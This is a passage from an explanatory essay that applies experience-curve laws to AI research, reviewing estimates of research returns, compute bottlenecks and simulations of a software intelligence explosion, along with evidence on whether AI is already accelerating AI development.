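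The commenter answered that such gaps do occur. Modern engineers can build a rope bridge that holds on the first try, whereas an ancient culture might have needed a thousand failures. The author accepted the example but thought it could equally show a very large one-time gain from the discovery of the scientific method, which looks like a steeper slope because it arrives gradually.

The author also acknowledged that the slope might change, depending on why experience curves exist. If each improvement takes more work because the technology has become more complex, the slope depends mostly on the technology. If it takes more work because human minds increasingly struggle with the complexity, a superintelligence could have a steeper curve. The author considered the first explanation the usual one. Existing data can't settle this, because humans did the learning in every measured case.

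Another possibility is that intelligence determines where learning stops, in which case humans might reach their limit long before a superintelligence did. The commenter imagined ten-year-olds running a robot company and asked whether they would just need ten times as many robots to reach the same cost. The author thought they might never get a robot to work at all, or might stop improving while their robots were still hugely expensive.

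For robots, such a limit eventually matters more than the slope. If the cost can never fall below a share f of its starting level, the growth rate can never exceed k/f, and growth eventually becomes exponential whatever the slope. If human engineers could cut the cost of a robot only to 10% of its starting level, the doubling time would never fall below five weeks. If a superintelligence could cut it to 1%, the minimum doubling time would be just under four days.

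## 2024 to 2026: what measured AI progress says about returns to experience

Davidson and Hadshar had to take the exponents for their robots from other industries. AI developers have records of their own computing power, staff and results, so it should be possible to measure the returns to experience in AI research directly. But almost all of these quantities have grown exponentially for years, which creates the same difficulty as with solar modules.

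### A power law in compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train an AI model. According to scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, a language model's prediction error falls roughly as a power of its training compute, down to a floor that more training can't remove. This is the form of Wright's law, with error in place of cost and compute in place of experience. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

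Sahal's identity therefore applies. If the exponent is 0.05 and compute grows fivefold a year, g is ln 5, or 1.61, and the error falls by about 8% a year (0.05 × 1.61 = 0.08). Progress plotted against time looks steady, and the graph doesn't show whether it came from the compute or from the passing years.

Dividing the growth rate of METR's time horizon by that of compute gives a Wright exponent in the same way. The time horizon here is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic put the recent doubling time at roughly four months. The exponents in the table are rough calculations, not published estimates.

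| Doubling time of the horizon | Yearly growth rate, m | Exponent if compute grows fivefold a year | Exponent if compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.19 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 4 months | 2.08 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The exponents in the second row are less reliable. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had reached that range. Cunningham and colleagues also say there is little data on training compute since 2024. If compute has grown faster too, the exponent may have risen less than the table suggests. But compute would have had to grow about 17-fold a year to explain the whole change with an exponent of 0.74.

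The exponent of 1.3 can't be compared directly with the threshold of 1, above which an AI doing research on fixed hardware speeds itself up. The threshold applies to an exponent relating research output per unit of hardware to cumulative research effort, whereas 1.3 relates the length of tasks to training compute, which companies have to buy. A model with twice the time horizon doesn't necessarily do research twice as fast. If research speed grew as the square root of the horizon, its exponent in training compute would be only 0.65. The calculation also counts all the gains from better algorithms as gains from compute, the usual bias from leaving out a trend.

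### Compute with the algorithms held fixed

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, relate the horizon to compute instead of dates. In their model, it depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The growth rate of the horizon is then

m = γ·(growth rate of compute + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency)

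Here γ is the exponent with the algorithms held fixed. The estimate comes from comparing models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were trained with nearly the same methods. Most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. On logarithmic axes, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups compared, and 95% after correcting for models that had too much or too little training data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute makes the horizon a little less than three times as long.

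At that exponent, fivefold yearly growth in compute would by itself double the horizon only every 11 months. The rest of the progress must have come from algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms became 3.5 times as efficient each year, but their 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times because they had only two model families and few horizon measurements.

Faster algorithmic progress could also explain most of the recent change in the horizon without any change in γ. The highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list is a tenfold gain in efficiency per year, which would double the horizon every 4.7 months if compute also grew fivefold per year. A doubling time of four months would require an efficiency gain of about 20-fold per year.

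### Returns in chess engines and other software

The exponent that matters for a self-improving AI is the returns parameter, r. The simplest way to estimate it is to use Sahal's identity again and divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production* and show how misleading it can be.

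Erdil and his coauthors have their best data on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, so tests per day can serve as a measure of research effort. The researchers converted each gain in chess rating into a gain in efficiency, which is how much less computing the new version needs to play as well as the old one. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives a naive r of 2.4. They then fitted Jones's equation to the full record, allowing for random fluctuations and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network, and got an r of only 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

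Part of the gap probably arises because the naive method uses tests per day instead of the cumulative number of tests, which grows much faster early in a project. If the total excludes tests before 2013, this difference alone lowers the naive estimate by about two-fifths.

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software, using less data. The range for Stockfish in the table follows from its standard error.

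| Software | 90% range for r |
|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logical puzzles) | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 0.25–3.10 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. For the two kinds of AI in the table, the data are consistent with either a loop that speeds up or one that fizzles out.

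Data for the American economy as a whole have the problem that Nordhaus described for experience curves. The number of researchers and the level of productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data provide only about three years' worth of information for telling apart the two exponents in Jones's equation. The data don't even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The Stockfish record is better in this respect because testing rose and fell while efficiency kept improving. Progress was faster when there was more testing, but the developers might have tested more when they saw that progress was easy.

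### Forethought's simulations

The most detailed attempt to turn such estimates into a forecast is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They start with an r of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it for a scenario in which AI has taken over all AI research and compute stays constant.

| Adjustment | Reason | r |
|---|---|---|
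| None | Training efficiency compared with the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Capability | More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training | Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Fixed compute for experiments | Past researchers had more compute every year | 3 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | Each new scale used to offer its own easy improvements | 1.7 |
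| Later start | Many easy improvements will be gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

The estimated range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that r is above 1. Several steps in the estimate are little more than guesses. For example, the first adjustment doubles r based on small experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Without that step, the final median would be 0.6.

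In the simulation, AI systems replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Software progress immediately speeds up by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. After that, each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next one by

2^(p·(1/r − 1))

Doubling the number of parallel researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. The median value of p is 0.3, which is below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and need compute. With an r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. The simulation also lowers r steadily as software approaches its limits, which Davidson and Houlden guess are 6 to 16 factors of ten away. In the median case, r falls below 1 after a sixth of that distance, and progress begins to slow.

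They report the chance that software improvements alone would fit several years of recent AI progress into a short time. They assume that only half of recent progress came from software, so fitting three years into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The third column of the table shows how often the initial speed-up would be enough for this without any later acceleration, calculated from the distribution they assumed.

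| AI progress achieved | Average speed-up required | Chance that the initial speed-up is large enough | Simulated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 6 | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 20 | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 18 | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 60 | 0% | 12% |

Over a year, the simulated chances are almost the same as those from the initial speed-up alone. The headline results therefore depend mainly on how much faster research becomes when AI takes over, which Davidson and Houlden estimated largely from surveys and judgment. The feedback loop matters over four months, where it doubles the chance of three years of progress and accounts for the entire chance of ten years.

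More recent estimates of r are no more conclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central values between 1.2 and 1.9 from a 2025 study of three subfields by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. Davidson is a coauthor, so this isn't an independent check on Forethought. According to Whitfill and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI alone was about 0.95.

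Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. Both seem to have tripled each year, which gives an r of about 1. The result depends on how efficiency is measured. Published estimates of efficiency gains include 2.5 times and 10 times a year, which would give an r of 0.8 and 2.1 respectively if research inputs tripled.

### Experiments need compute

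An AI that does research on fixed hardware can multiply its own labor but not its experiments. Suppose that research input is a mixture of labor L and compute for experiments E:

research input = L^α·E^(1−α)

When labor and compute grow together, α makes no difference. But if compute (E) is fixed and only labor (L) grows, software progress speeds itself up only if α·r is above 1. Forethought assumes α is 0.5. With that value, Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 for r would give an α·r of 0.6 to 0.95, all below 1.

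The true α could be even lower. If companies divide their spending efficiently, α equals labor's share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With an α of one-third, the range falls to 0.4–0.63.

Forethought reduced r for fixed compute only from 4 to 3. If researchers and compute had grown equally fast in the past, its α of 0.5 would imply a cut from 4 to 2, and the final median would be 0.8 instead of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the leading training runs. Those runs grew along with the supply of compute, so researchers made their past progress without being able to run more experiments of that size. Davidson and Houlden also cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth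 of their compute would slow them down by only 40%. This implies an exponent of about 0.22 for compute and an α closer to 0.8, though the researchers were guessing about conditions they hadn't worked under.

The formula may be too optimistic, because it lets labor replace compute without limit. Under it, a million researchers sharing a single computer would still get more done than a thousand. If labor and compute are complements, as drivers and trucks are, extra labor soon becomes useless and growth on fixed compute stalls, however high r is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines the question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labor and compute were substitutes in the paper's basic model, but complements in a second model that accounts for the need for experiments to keep up with the size of the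 leading models.

So the dispute is about whether small experiments reveal what works at large scale. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, and that more research could improve these extrapolations. Cunningham and colleagues, however, report evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, by about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5. If new algorithms help only at ever larger scales, a company with fixed compute would run out of useful ones. But developers may have found algorithms for large scales because they expected to have more compute every year. If their compute had been fixed, they would have looked for different ones.

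Some research tasks may also remain beyond AI for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which better technology both makes AI labor cheaper and reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so cheaper AI labor helps little unless the human share shrinks. The model leaves out compute bottlenecks.

### Has AI already accelerated AI research?

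AI companies report that their models do a fast-growing share of their work. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic measured both shares itself and used its own models to rate the work for the second.

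The share of work that AI does differs from the speed-up it produces. If AI did 26% of a company's work instantly and for free, and people spent all their time on the other 74%, the company would get 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much done. The gain could be larger if AI also helped with the remaining work, and smaller if the 26% consisted of tasks that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

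Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or 4.5 points per doubling. If a model one point better makes research 15% more productive, and r is 1, algorithms also become about 15% more efficient. That raises the index by 6.5 × 0.15, or about one more point. Each one-point gain then produces another, so 15% per point is the threshold.

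They compared this with a 2026 survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI for engineers was still doubtful. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive.

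The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4% per point. The threshold is just as uncertain because it depends on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%. The company would then be above the threshold according to Anthropic's survey, but still below it according to METR's. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit per point to keep rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

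The index shows no such acceleration yet. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If each year compute grows fourfold to fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, the 6.5-point rule predicts a rise of 16 to 18 points, so historical growth rates are more than enough to explain the trend. AI may still have contributed. Chip makers needed ever more researchers to keep Moore's law going at the same pace, and AI labor could be doing the work that would otherwise require extra researchers.

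Even a real acceleration could be brief. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one, the total compute needed can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such short accelerations because AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, as when it makes existing code run faster.

### What would tell the two laws apart

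As with solar modules, the two laws make different predictions only when input growth changes sharply. They would differ, for example, if the time horizon had been doubling every seven months and compute growth then halved on a log scale, from a factor of 5 a year to about 2.2.

| What drives the horizon | New doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 7 months | 11-fold |
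| Compute, plus algorithms that improve at the old rate | 10 months | 5.2-fold |
| Compute, with algorithms that also depend on it | 14 months | 3.3-fold |

Whitfill and colleagues assume the last of these because they argue that experiments limit algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028, they project that a one-month horizon will arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the trend implies. The delays grow if each doubling of compute helps less than the one before, and they found weak evidence that it does. Their starting trend ended in 2025 and growth has been faster since then, so the dates may be too late, but this doesn't affect the contrast between the laws.

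The reason for a slowdown in compute growth would matter as much as its size. If investors cut spending because models had stopped improving, slow progress would have caused the slowdown. Data center cancellations for unrelated reasons would be better evidence, just as orders driven by wartime needs were better evidence than orders driven by price. Cunningham and colleagues mention that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. But developers may build elsewhere, in which case compute growth would hardly change.

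A sudden increase in AI research labor would test the feedback loop more directly. With Forethought's median p of 0.3, ten times as much labor would double the pace of software progress. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, the capability index would then rise by about 25 points a year instead of 18. Under Moore's law, it would still rise by 18. Such an increase may have begun. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But it didn't report the share itself, which would be only 1% if it had started at 0.01%.

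A jump in labor without faster progress still wouldn't prove Moore's law right, because a shortage of compute for experiments would have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies distinguish these explanations by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. A simpler version is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. If doubling both helped far more than the two separate gains combined, labor and compute would be complements, and an AI on fixed hardware would soon run short of compute for experiments.
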